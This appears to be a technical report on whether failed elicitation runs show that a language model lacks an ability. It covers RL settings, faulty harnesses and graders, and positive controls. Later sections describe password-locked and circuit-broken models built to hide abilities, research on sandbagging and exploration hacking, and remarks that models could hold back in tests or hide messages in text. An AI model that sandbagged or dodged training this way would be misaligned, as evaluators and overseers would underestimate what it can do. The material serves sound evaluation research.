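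When the researchers trained on several closely spaced lengths at once, such as 4, 6 and 10 digits, the model began to improve on each length after making progress on an easier one. With wide gaps, such as 4, 10 and 18 digits, performance on the hardest length stayed at zero throughout.

### Telling a stuck run from one at its ceiling

A score may stay flat because the model had almost nothing to learn from, or because it had plenty and stopped improving. The share of groups with both successful and failed rollouts usually distinguishes the two cases. If 40% of groups are mixed and the average score has not moved for several hundred steps, the model has reached its limit under those settings. If only 0.1% are mixed, the run has barely tested whether the model can learn.

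*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the pass rate as an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute. One parameter is the level that the curve approaches, so in principle the fit can estimate a run's ceiling before the run reaches it. But the fits leave out the early part of training, usually the first 1,500 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), because including it makes them unstable. The 1,000-step runs on Manufactoria used about 1,150 GPU-hours each, and the two-day run by Gandhi and colleagues used about 190. The comparison is rough because the models and processors differ, but runs of this size may be too short for such a fit to be meaningful.

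A curve that levels off can fit a model's scores well without proving that they have a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with RL on mathematics alone and on mathematics and code together, then fitted two curves to the scores, one that levels off and one that rises without limit as the logarithm of compute grows. Both fitted the observed range well, but they would give opposite predictions for ten times the compute.

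Runs that collapse fit neither shape. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) takes the highest score before the collapse, or within the available compute, as the ceiling. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but for an evaluator that peak is only a lower limit on what the model could reach.

Comparing the model with others gives independent evidence. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts fresh text, strongly predicts its score after a given amount of RL. This relationship strengthens as RL compute grows, and is stronger than the one between pretraining loss and the score before RL. If a model scores far below others with the same pretraining loss and the same training, its settings may be at fault. The study's evidence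 on ceilings comes only from its 20M models, the one size with enough data to fit an S-shaped curve, so it is weak evidence about a model with several billion parameters.

Sometimes the logs cannot distinguish between the explanations for a failure. After the partial-credit stage, the full-pass rate looked like zero in both the HAS run and the PREPEND run, but only the HAS model went on to learn. If the log contains no full successes, the evaluator has to change the run to find out more, for example by adding partial credit, easier tasks or a few worked examples.

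An all-zero log is evidence only that the starting model rarely, if ever, succeeds on the training tasks under the reward used. With a pass-or-fail reward, a model that never succeeds barely changes, so its rollouts are close to repeated attempts by the same model. By the rule of three, 768,000 failures (1,000 steps at 768 rollouts each) put its average success rate on those tasks below about 1 in 250,000.

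### Settings that decide the outcome

The learning rate controls how much each update changes the weights. If it is too low, the model may still be close to its starting point when training ends, and if it is too high, training can destroy abilities the model already had. The right value depends on how much of the model the evaluator trains. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, whereas LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, so it needs much less memory.

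LoRA seems to be less forgiving of a poor learning rate than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two methods on sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, with 15 random seeds each. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. The best rate turned out to be a quarter of the planned one for both methods. Using the planned rate instead lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points, more than its 2-point gap to full fine-tuning, and lowered full fine-tuning's score by only 0.2. The study did not use RL, and its classification task is much easier than acting over many steps.

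A wider search had similar results. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, tested plain LoRA and nine variants on mathematics, common-sense reasoning, code and instruction following, varying the learning rate, batch size, rank (the size of the added weights) and length of training. The ten methods' best scores were within 1–2% of each other but came at different learning rates. Comparing the methods at a single rate would have made some look much worse than they are.

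The share of weights trained probably matters less in RL than in supervised fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in RL even at the smallest ranks, and an argument that RL updates need little capacity. *SRPO* (2026) trains a model on reflections on its own attempts. With LoRA at rank 128, which trains 1.3% as many weights as full fine-tuning, the model reached 97.8% of the accuracy it reached with full fine-tuning on competition mathematics problems. *SRPO* also cites an earlier finding that LoRA trails full fine-tuning by 13% in large-scale supervised training. An evaluator who used LoRA to imitate hundreds of thousands of transcripts therefore has more reason to repeat the run with full fine-tuning than one who used it for RL.

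The choice of RL algorithm can matter on long tasks. PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, trains a second model, a critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going at each point. DAPO has no critic and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same credit. In *NINJA*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO and DAPO on finding the code responsible for a reported software fault. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight coding model, in a system where a coordinator picks files and sends separate inspectors to read them. The table gives the accuracy of the system's top five guesses on SWE-Bench-Lite, a set of real software faults.

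| Training | Correct file | Correct function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 71.1% |
| PPO only | 84.8% | 69.5% |
| Imitation only | 82.3% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, then DAPO | 88.2% | 74.5% |
| Imitation, then PPO | 90.6% | 77.3% |

An evaluator who had run only PPO and looked at functions would have concluded that training made the model slightly worse. But PPO after a short stage of imitation scored more than six points above the untrained model. PPO also beat DAPO by two to three points, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the critic, because it can separate good decisions from bad ones within a long rollout.

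The margins of error, about half a point, come from testing each trained model three times, so they do not show how much the scores would vary if the team repeated the training. The comparison also changes more than the critic, because PPO used 256 tasks with one rollout each and DAPO used 64 tasks with four rollouts each. The reward included partial credit for overlap with the right answer and for tool calls that ran without error, so the model always had something to learn from. The experiment therefore shows how settings affect the size of a gain, but it does not show which algorithm works better when successes are rare.

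Group size matters little when successes are rare. An evaluator can divide 768 rollouts into 96 groups of 8, 48 groups of 16 or 12 groups of 64. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the expected number of groups with a success is about 0.75 per step in all three cases. Only more rollouts or an easier way to earn a reward will raise it much. Group size matters more when the model succeeds often. At a success rate of 50%, half of all groups of 2 have mixed scores, compared with 99% of groups of 8.

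Training a model to imitate example solutions before RL is called a warm-up, and a few hundred examples can be enough. Fang and colleagues used 462 transcripts for the coordinator and 275 for the inspectors, all generated by Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model. They report that the untrained model sometimes broke the required output format or made tool calls that failed, and that the warm-up reduced these errors. In the simplified setting of Huang and colleagues, supervised training also gets past the flat region where RL stalls, because it corrects the model at every step instead of only at the end. Training with partial credit can also serve as a warm-up. On the REGEX puzzles, which Qwen3-4B could occasionally solve beforehand, 100 steps of it made later training faster and steadier.

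Training on easier tasks first can help a model learn a hard one, but only if the easier tasks are of the right kind. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the hard HAS puzzles. After REGEX puzzles, which also involve matching patterns on the tape, the model reached near-complete mastery of HAS. After COMPR puzzles, which involve comparing numbers with the colours as binary digits, its pass rate on HAS stayed low. An evaluator who had tried only the COMPR sequence could easily have wrongly concluded that the model was incapable of learning HAS.

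For RL, the evaluator needs to know how often the model in training succeeds on each task. Filtering tasks with a stronger model does not measure this. The o3 filter that Gandhi and colleagues applied shows that a task is solvable, but a 7-billion-parameter model might still never solve it, even by luck.

### How many settings to try

Elicitation works only if several training choices are all workable. If an evaluator makes six independent choices and each has a 70% chance of being workable, the whole combination works about 12% of the time (0.7^6). Suppose 1 in 10 plausible combinations would succeed with a model that has the potential to act as an agent. Ten random tries would then all fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The evaluator needs 29 tries to bring that chance below 5%.

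If a model can learn the task, each combination of training settings might still have only a 10% chance of success. At that rate, ten different combinations all failing would lower a 50% belief that the model could learn the task to about 26%, assuming no false successes. After 29 failures, it would fall to about 4.5%. These figures also assume that the tries are independent, which is not the case for ten learning rates tried on the same unsuitable task set, since they will all fail together.

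At about 1,150 GPU-hours per run, as in the Manufactoria experiments, 29 full runs would take more than 33,000 GPU-hours. Evaluators usually save compute by giving each combination a short trial and continuing only the promising ones. But short trials are biased against runs that plateau and then jump. An evaluator who stopped every trial at 100 steps and kept only those with a rising pass rate would have discarded the successful HAS run. Tracking partial credit or the number of individual successes during the trials reduces this bias but cannot remove it.

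Starting from a recipe that has worked on a similar model helps more than trying more random settings. If half of such recipes would transfer to the new model, the chance that three of them all fail is only 12.5%. An evaluator who varies the learning rate around a published recipe can also check that the best value lies inside the range tested. If the score is still improving at the edge of the range, the evaluator needs to test values beyond it.

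### When example solutions hold a model back

Supervised fine-tuning avoids exploration failure because the examples already contain successes, but it trains the model to imitate the demonstrators. Redwood Research argues that this draws out a model's full ability only if the demonstrators perform at least as well as the model could, and gives several reasons why they may not.

A model's best strategy may be one that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did, and some produced huge branching chains of reasoning. An agent trained to copy the experts could lose strategies that work better for it. A model may also have abilities that a demonstrator lacks, such as recognising the owner of an anonymous account from its writing style and content.

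Good demonstrations are also expensive, so an evaluator may have too few. Redwood Research notes that people can partly make up for their limits by putting more effort into each action. A person can spend a week preparing an action that an agent produces in five minutes, so the demonstrations may be better than the model's own actions even if the person could not match the model at normal speed.

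Another difficulty is that the model sees steps someone else wrote in training, but its own steps in a test. A model that could recognise its own text might therefore imitate well in training and hold back in the test. One proposed remedy is to insert human steps into the model's own attempts at irregular points, so that it cannot predict who will write the next step.

In Fang and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote the example transcripts, found the right file 84.0% of the time and the right function 76.3% of the time. Qwen3-Coder-30B, working in the same system, scored lower than Haiku on both measures after imitation alone (82.3% and 71.8%) and higher on both after PPO (90.6% and 77.3%). An evaluator who had used only supervised fine-tuning would have underestimated Qwen's ability, although the teacher was another AI system and the gap after imitation could also reflect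 the small number of examples.

Imitation is sometimes the stronger method, and it produced the best of the five Qwen3-8B results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 compared earlier. RL can also miss the strategies that imitation misses. Redwood Research points out that there can be too many strategies to search. For example, a model could hide messages in ordinary-looking text in many ways. A model could also deliberately avoid promising strategies, so that training never reinforces them. People can counter this by proposing a strategy and checking that the model really tries it. This also helps when a model simply hasn't happened to try a strategy that works, since it supplies the first success that RL needs.

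### What the logs must show

Before a failed training run counts as evidence against the budget claim or the latent-ability claim, its logs should show that the run had a fair chance of succeeding. An evaluator should look for the following:

- A supply of successes. The log should give the share of groups with mixed scores at each step and the total number of successful rollouts. If there were almost none, the run shows that the model rarely succeeds by chance, and little about whether it could learn.
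- A score that stopped improving while the model still had successes to learn from. The evaluator should measure it on fresh tasks of the training kind at regular intervals, such as every 25 steps, and judge the length of the flat stretch against plateaus like the 450 steps on HAS.
- The best checkpoint as well as the last. Choosing the best one on a separate set of tasks avoids counting a lucky test score as an improvement.
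- Every combination of settings tried, including abandoned ones, with the number of steps each ran and the reason for stopping it.
- A learning rate with worse results on both sides of it, found separately for each training method.
- At least one run that combined imitation with RL, or a reason why that was impossible.

The Qwen2.5-7B run by Gandhi and colleagues almost certainly had many successes to learn from, since it improved greatly on fresh tasks from the team's own generator. Before treating its low Terminal-Bench score as evidence about what a larger budget could achieve, an evaluator would also need to check whether the score on those fresh tasks was still rising when training stopped. If it was, the sensible next step is to continue the run.

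## Checking the tasks, the tools and the harness

A low final score may come from a fault outside the model, even when the training log looks normal. The harness may garble the model's commands, a time limit may cut it off, or the scoring program may reject correct work. Such a fault usually affects every run in a project, so repeating the run does not expose it, but reading the transcripts often does.

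### How a capable model can fail

For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of transcripts from agent benchmarks and collected published cases in which a score understated what a model could do. In some evaluations, tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool frequently raised performance by over 10%. The benchmark, the harness and the model's provider may each add instructions, and these can conflict. Some models refuse a task, others stop working on it without explanation, and scoring programs record both as failures.

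Limits on time and tokens can also determine a score. When a timeout cuts runs short, small gains in efficiency produce large differences in accuracy. In simulated cyber attacks, agents improved by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in their token allowance. An evaluator testing the budget claim therefore has to allow at least as many tokens as the assumed user could afford.

An agent can fail a task because of the machine it runs on. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that repeated attempts can all fail because they share a limit, such as too little memory.

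### The gpt-oss harness

When OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it reported that the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, solved 62.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The same model scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses an open-source harness. OpenAI had used its own harness and disclosed little about it.

Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, found in the leaderboard's logs that the model had called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the harness did not define it. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to edit files with a built-in tool of that name, so the model had not invented it. When Mavrin added the tool from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this type of failure disappeared.

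To find other tools the model expected, Mavrin then gave it prompts with no tools defined and recorded what it tried to call. When asked to list its tools, the model named more than 170, most of them made up. Its attempted calls were a better guide and pointed to a handful of tools for running commands, listing directories, searching, opening files and applying patches.

Where the harness defined the tools also mattered. In OpenAI's documentation, the definitions go in the developer message, which carries the application's instructions, but the model did not call the tools reliably with that setup. It did once Mavrin moved the definitions to the system message, which comes first and sets the model's basic configuration. On prompts that asked the model to explore a codebase, its use of the directory-listing tool rose from 29.4% with no definition to 98.6%.

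For the second fix, Mavrin wrote a harness that reads and writes Harmony directly. Harmony is the message format OpenAI trained gpt-oss on, and it puts reasoning, tool calls and final answers in separate channels. The software that people use to run the model converts Harmony into more common formats and back, which can distort the output.

With both fixes, the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified at high reasoning effort, compared with the 60.7% OpenAI had published. At medium effort it scored 53.3%, compared with a published 53.2%.

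Mavrin did not rerun gpt-oss-120b, so the paper's claim that the harness caused that model's 36-point gap is inferred from the logs and from the smaller model's recovery. The leaderboard has no entry for gpt-oss-20b, and Mavrin assumes that it would score no higher than gpt-oss-120b. The final test changed the tools and the format together, so it does not show how much each contributed. In the high-effort runs, Mavrin retried any attempt that overflowed the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), which could have raised the score a little. The medium-effort runs had no such retries and matched the published figure just as closely.

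An evaluator who used the leaderboard harness and set a pass mark of 40% would have reported a negative result for gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI says can solve most of these problems. Fine-tuning might fix the mismatch by teaching the model the new tools, but that would use part of the training budget. With RL, a model that starts out making malformed calls also has fewer successes to learn from. Counting unparseable replies and calls to undefined tools takes minutes and would have exposed the problem before any training.

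### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its models did badly on the benchmark and reported the cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

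OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old moves, used compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but the organisation that runs the benchmark soon measured a similar effect.

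ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model from its release day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the context-management features its developer built. The technology news site TNW notes in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also admits that its own coverage had compared Astra's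 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

Holding the harness fixed is right for ranking models, but an evaluator who wants an upper limit on one model's ability needs the best harness that an outside user could build or download. The neutral harness would have understated Astra's score by 37 points. With open weights, users can also write harnesses that read the model's raw output, as Mavrin did.

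### Scoring that rejects correct work

SWE-bench Verified scores a model's proposed fix by running tests from the original software project that are hidden from the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the problem description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

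In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one problem asked for a change to a diagram tool, but the tests imported a function called get_annotation that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix without a function of that name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three, and models often fixed only the described bug and failed. Another 5.1% had other faults.

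OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 runs, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is lower. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If the tests for those problems rejected every correct solution, a model able to solve half of the benchmark would score about 42%. Faults on this scale matter when a score falls just short of the pass mark, but they cannot explain a score near zero.

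Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. For instance, some expected answers contradicted the airline's written policy, and some of the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous. They scored 13 models by the share of tasks each solved in all five attempts. The average score was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% without the 25 faulty ones.

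Removing tasks that models fail always raises the average, so the doubling is meaningful only if the 25 tasks were really faulty. Kirgis and colleagues checked each one by hand. The two averages also imply that the models passed the faulty tasks only about 2% of the time, so almost all the successes came from the sound half of the test.

Grading rules can be too strict even when the task is sound. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. According to Anthropic, the grader had rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, some instructions were ambiguous, and some results varied from run to run, so nobody could have reproduced them exactly. After the team fixed these problems and switched to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic also reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI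 agents, found misconfigured tasks in its own benchmark. Agents were told to reach a stated score but got credit only for exceeding it, so models that followed the instructions lost marks.

The replacement for a faulty benchmark may be faulty too. In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. Such faults raise the false-success rate, which also weakens the evidence from a failure.

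### When the faulty score is also the reward

In RL, the scoring program affects both what the model learns and how the evaluator judges it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, distinguishes false positives, which reward and so reinforce wrong behaviour, from false negatives, which penalise correct behaviour.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a formula for the combined effect. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that the program rewards a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a correct one. On average, a correct attempt then earns 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so errors scale its training signal by

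J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If the program wrongly rewards 10% of bad attempts and rejects 30% of good ones, J (1 minus the sum of these two rates) is 0.6. Training still pushes the model toward correct attempts, but more slowly. If the two rates add up to 1, the reward carries no information about which attempts were correct.

The formula is reassuring if errors are random, because more rollouts can then make up for a weaker signal, but real test faults are rarely random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so that program is always rewarded. The same reasoning applies to tests that reject correct work. Suppose 35% of the training tasks demand a function name that the model cannot know. The average J is 0.65, but the model gets a full signal from 65% of the tasks and none from the others. If the faulty tasks are also the longest,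 it may never learn to do long tasks.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic. Its experiments train models to write code while flipping some test results at random, then score the trained models with correct tests. In the main experiments, the flips are as likely to turn a fail into a pass as the reverse. Faults found in practice can be much more lopsided. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which set coding agents to revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own scoring programs, of which 24 rejected correct work and only two accepted incorrect work.

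False positives can also produce a negative result. One of those two defects let a short program earn full marks as a fluid-dynamics simulator without simulating anything, by evaluating the solutions printed in the task description. A model trained on such a reward would score steadily higher in training but show no improvement on a sound test, which could easily look like a lack of ability.

### Tests that every model fails

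A test also provides no evidence if it is so hard that capable and incapable models both score zero, which is called a floor effect. The detection rate is then close to zero, and when q1 and q0 are both zero, the formula for updating the odds multiplies them by 1 / 1. An evaluator who was 80% confident beforehand should still be 80% confident afterwards, however many tasks the test contains.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness. That harness kept even strong models near the bottom of the scale, so the score could not show whether GPT-5.5 was very bad at the games or held back by the harness. A later section examines the zero scores on cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing hacking skills) in OpenAI's gpt-oss study.

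Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. This advice does not apply to a small open-weight model, which may fail a hundred times because the task is too hard for it. The evaluator can tell the two cases apart by running a reference solution through the scoring program. If the reference solution fails, the task is faulty. If it passes, the task is possible, but it could still be too hard for any current model in that harness unless a strong model has solved it there.

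Tasks of graded difficulty make a floor effect easier to see. Success rates should fall gradually from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to almost zero on the hardest. If a model fails even the easy tasks, such as creating a named file, the evaluator should suspect the harness first. If it succeeds on the easy tasks and fails more often as they get harder, its zero scores on the hardest tasks are more likely to reflect its real limits.

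### When the training tasks are too narrow

Training tasks can be free of errors and still cover too few of the skills the test requires. Suppose each test task requires finding files, writing code and diagnosing errors, and the model manages each of these 30% of the time. It then completes about 2.7% of the test tasks (0.3³). If all the training tasks are about finding files, and training raises that skill to 90%, the model will do much better on new tasks from the same generator, but its test score will rise only to about 8%. The evaluator might conclude that the model cannot become an agent, although training on the other two skills might have worked just as well.

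The run by Gandhi and colleagues, whose model improved far more on their own generated tasks than on Terminal-Bench 2.0, fits this pattern, but the test tasks may also have been too hard for a model of that size. To help distinguish these explanations, the evaluator could write a few dozen tasks that are as easy as the training tasks but cover the subjects of the test. A high score would suggest that difficulty is the obstacle, while a low score would suggest that the skills did not transfer.

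The harness can be too narrow in the same way. Devstral Small 2, another open-weight coding model, scores 68.0% on SWE-bench Verified in its developer's harness and 56.4% in the leaderboard's. Mavrin argues that any model trained on one set of tools and one format may do worse in a generic harness. An evaluator who trains a model in one harness and tests it in another could create the same mismatch. To address this, the evaluator can use the same harness for both, or run the test in each and keep the higher score.

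### METR's test of o1-preview

METR ran into most of these problems at once when it evaluated OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. METR had access to the model for only about ten days before its release. It worked around failures that seemed to come from the set-up, and a little work on the harness improved performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

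METR concluded that it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities in the time available, because the model's reasoning and planning seemed strong, small changes had helped a great deal, and the rate of potentially fixable failures was still high. The second reason is a useful test in general. If the last few days of work on a harness raised the score noticeably, the next few probably would too.

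Not every failure that looks fixable is easy to fix. One METR researcher informally estimated that, with earlier models, a small effort could fix about half of the failures METR had attributed to the set-up. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a model's true ability equals its score plus all the failures attributed to the set-up.

In June 2025, METR was similarly cautious about six open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks, spent roughly one working day per model on elicitation, and acknowledged that other harnesses might draw out much better performance. It also plotted performance against the number of tokens used to check whether the token limit was holding the models back. For five of the six, METR expected little benefit from a higher limit. It could not rule out a benefit for Qwen2.5-72B, because the service that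 ran the model was too unreliable for longer runs.

### Checks in order

1. Read the failed runs. With 89 test tasks, an evaluator can read them all. With thousands, a good place to start is the tasks that nearly every model fails and those that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones, which is how Kirgis and colleagues found the faults in τ-Bench. Failures that all look alike are another warning sign. The log has to include the full instructions, the tool definitions and the grader's decision, or the reader cannot tell what went wrong.

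2. Classify the causes, using rules written down beforehand. Crashes, undefined tools, lost instructions and over-strict checks are not the model's failures. Misunderstanding a technical idea, or forgetting information from earlier in the run, usually is. Some failures fall in between, such as checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out. For the budget claim, these belong with the fixable ones, because an outside user could train the habit away. Language models can do the first sorting, but people should check their work. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a review led by AI agents marked 200 tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 249.

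3. Repair the faults on a separate set of development tasks. Otherwise the evaluator may tune the harness to the test itself. If a faulty scoring program also supplied the reward in RL, the evaluator has to repeat the training too, since the model has already learned from the wrong signal.

4. Rerun every test task, including those the model passed. Retrying only the failures gives the model extra chances on exactly those tasks, and a repair can break something that used to work.

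5. Report the share of failures that were not the model's, before and after the repairs, with the causes.

An evaluator can check a negative result by counting every failure caused by the harness or the scoring as a success. Suppose a model solves 3 of 89 tasks, the pass mark is 20%, and the evaluator traces 20 of the 86 failures to these causes. If the model would have solved all 20 in a working set-up, its score would be 23 out of 89, or 26%, so the evaluator cannot yet report a negative result. If only 10 failures had these causes, the score would be at most 15%, and the result would stay negative.

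## Testing the procedure on models known to have the ability

Even after repairing the harness, the tasks and the training settings, an evaluator may not know how often the procedure detects an ability that a model has. A positive control measures this directly. The evaluator takes a model known to have the ability and tests it with the procedure planned for the real target, using the same harness, amount of data, budget and pass mark. Doing this with several such models gives an estimate of the detection rate, q1.

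Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind but almost never report the resulting rate, and that nobody can weigh a negative result without it.

Suitable controls are hard to find because the model must have the ability without showing it under ordinary prompting. A model that passes before any elicitation cannot be used to test the elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues note that only a few natural examples are known, so they built artificial ones.

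### Password-locked models

A password-locked model performs well on a task only if a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues trained each model to copy a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password, which by default was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They trained it to copy a much weaker model's answers when the password was missing or wrong.

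Because the password still works, the researchers can confirm that the model has the ability and measure how well it performs. They then try to recover that performance by training the model further without the password. The main experiments covered four tasks.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it copied | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Answers from GPT-4 |
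| MATH (mathematics problems with worked solutions) | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Answers from GPT-4 |
| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

On the three tasks with long answers, supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On MMLU, it took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer gives the model less to learn from than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

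The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the code-explanation task, even good demonstrations did not always recover full performance. Fine-tuning on the reference explanations left a large gap, which closed when the team instead used samples from the strong model that the locked model had originally copied.

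Training on demonstrations from one subject or difficulty level usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. This worked less consistently on MMLU, where the result depended on the subject. Such generalization is useful because an evaluator rarely has good demonstrations for every kind of task in a test.

### RL missed an ability that was there

RL is the natural choice when an evaluator can recognise a good answer but cannot write one. The most successful methods Greenblatt and colleagues tried were simple. In one, the locked model produced 640 attempts, the team fine-tuned it on the best 64, and they repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing and explaining code.

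RL worked much less well on MATH. A model that had learned to copy Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, almost never produced a correct solution, so RL had too few successes to reinforce. RL also failed when the team locked models to produce random text. A stronger starting point helped, and a short stage of supervised fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations often led to high scores in fewer steps than RL alone. The results do not include PPO because the team had difficulty getting it to work.

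The MATH run shows the value of a control. With an ordinary model, an evaluator could have read the low score as a lack of mathematical ability. Here the password proved that the model had the ability, so the procedure had failed to elicit it. The result also means that an evaluator cannot use a detection rate measured for supervised fine-tuning to interpret a failed RL run. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to hold back can keep their scores flat during RL, and that supervised fine-tuning recovered the ability.

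### Later comparisons disagree about fine-tuning

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared elicitation methods, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning, on password-locked models. According to Jang and colleagues' summary, methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

A later test on the same kinds of model gave less favourable results. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used two types of control from Hofstätter and colleagues, both made from Mistral models. One type was password-locked, and the other, called circuit-broken, had extra training meant to make the lock harder to undo. The table gives accuracy after elicitation and, where there was training, the spread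 over five training runs.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% ± 11.9 | 21.5% ± 11.0 | 55.2% ± 5.2 | 34.0% ± 10.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% ± 17.1 | 17.8% ± 4.2 | 58.4% ± 2.3 | 29.4% ± 10.7 |

On the password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning worked about twice as well as prompting, although the extra lock was supposed to make elicitation harder. Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which adjusts a small set of components inside the model, reached about 52% on both password-locked models. Fine-tuning therefore missed performance that another method could recover.

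A shortage of data probably explains much of this. The main comparison by Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that one correct demonstration fully restored the performance of every sandbagging model in its tests. A detection rate measured on one kind of lock with one amount of data may therefore be far off for a different lock or amount of data.

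Averages can also hide how often a procedure fails. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues made Qwen3-32B answer badly by using a prompt instead of changing its weights, then fine-tuned it on four demonstrations in five separate runs. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average score was 77.0% with a standard deviation of 32.4 points. Four runs at about 91% and one at 19% would give those figures, and the model had scored about 18% before training, so the procedure seems to have worked almost perfectly four times and failed completely once. The results on MMLU fit the same pattern.

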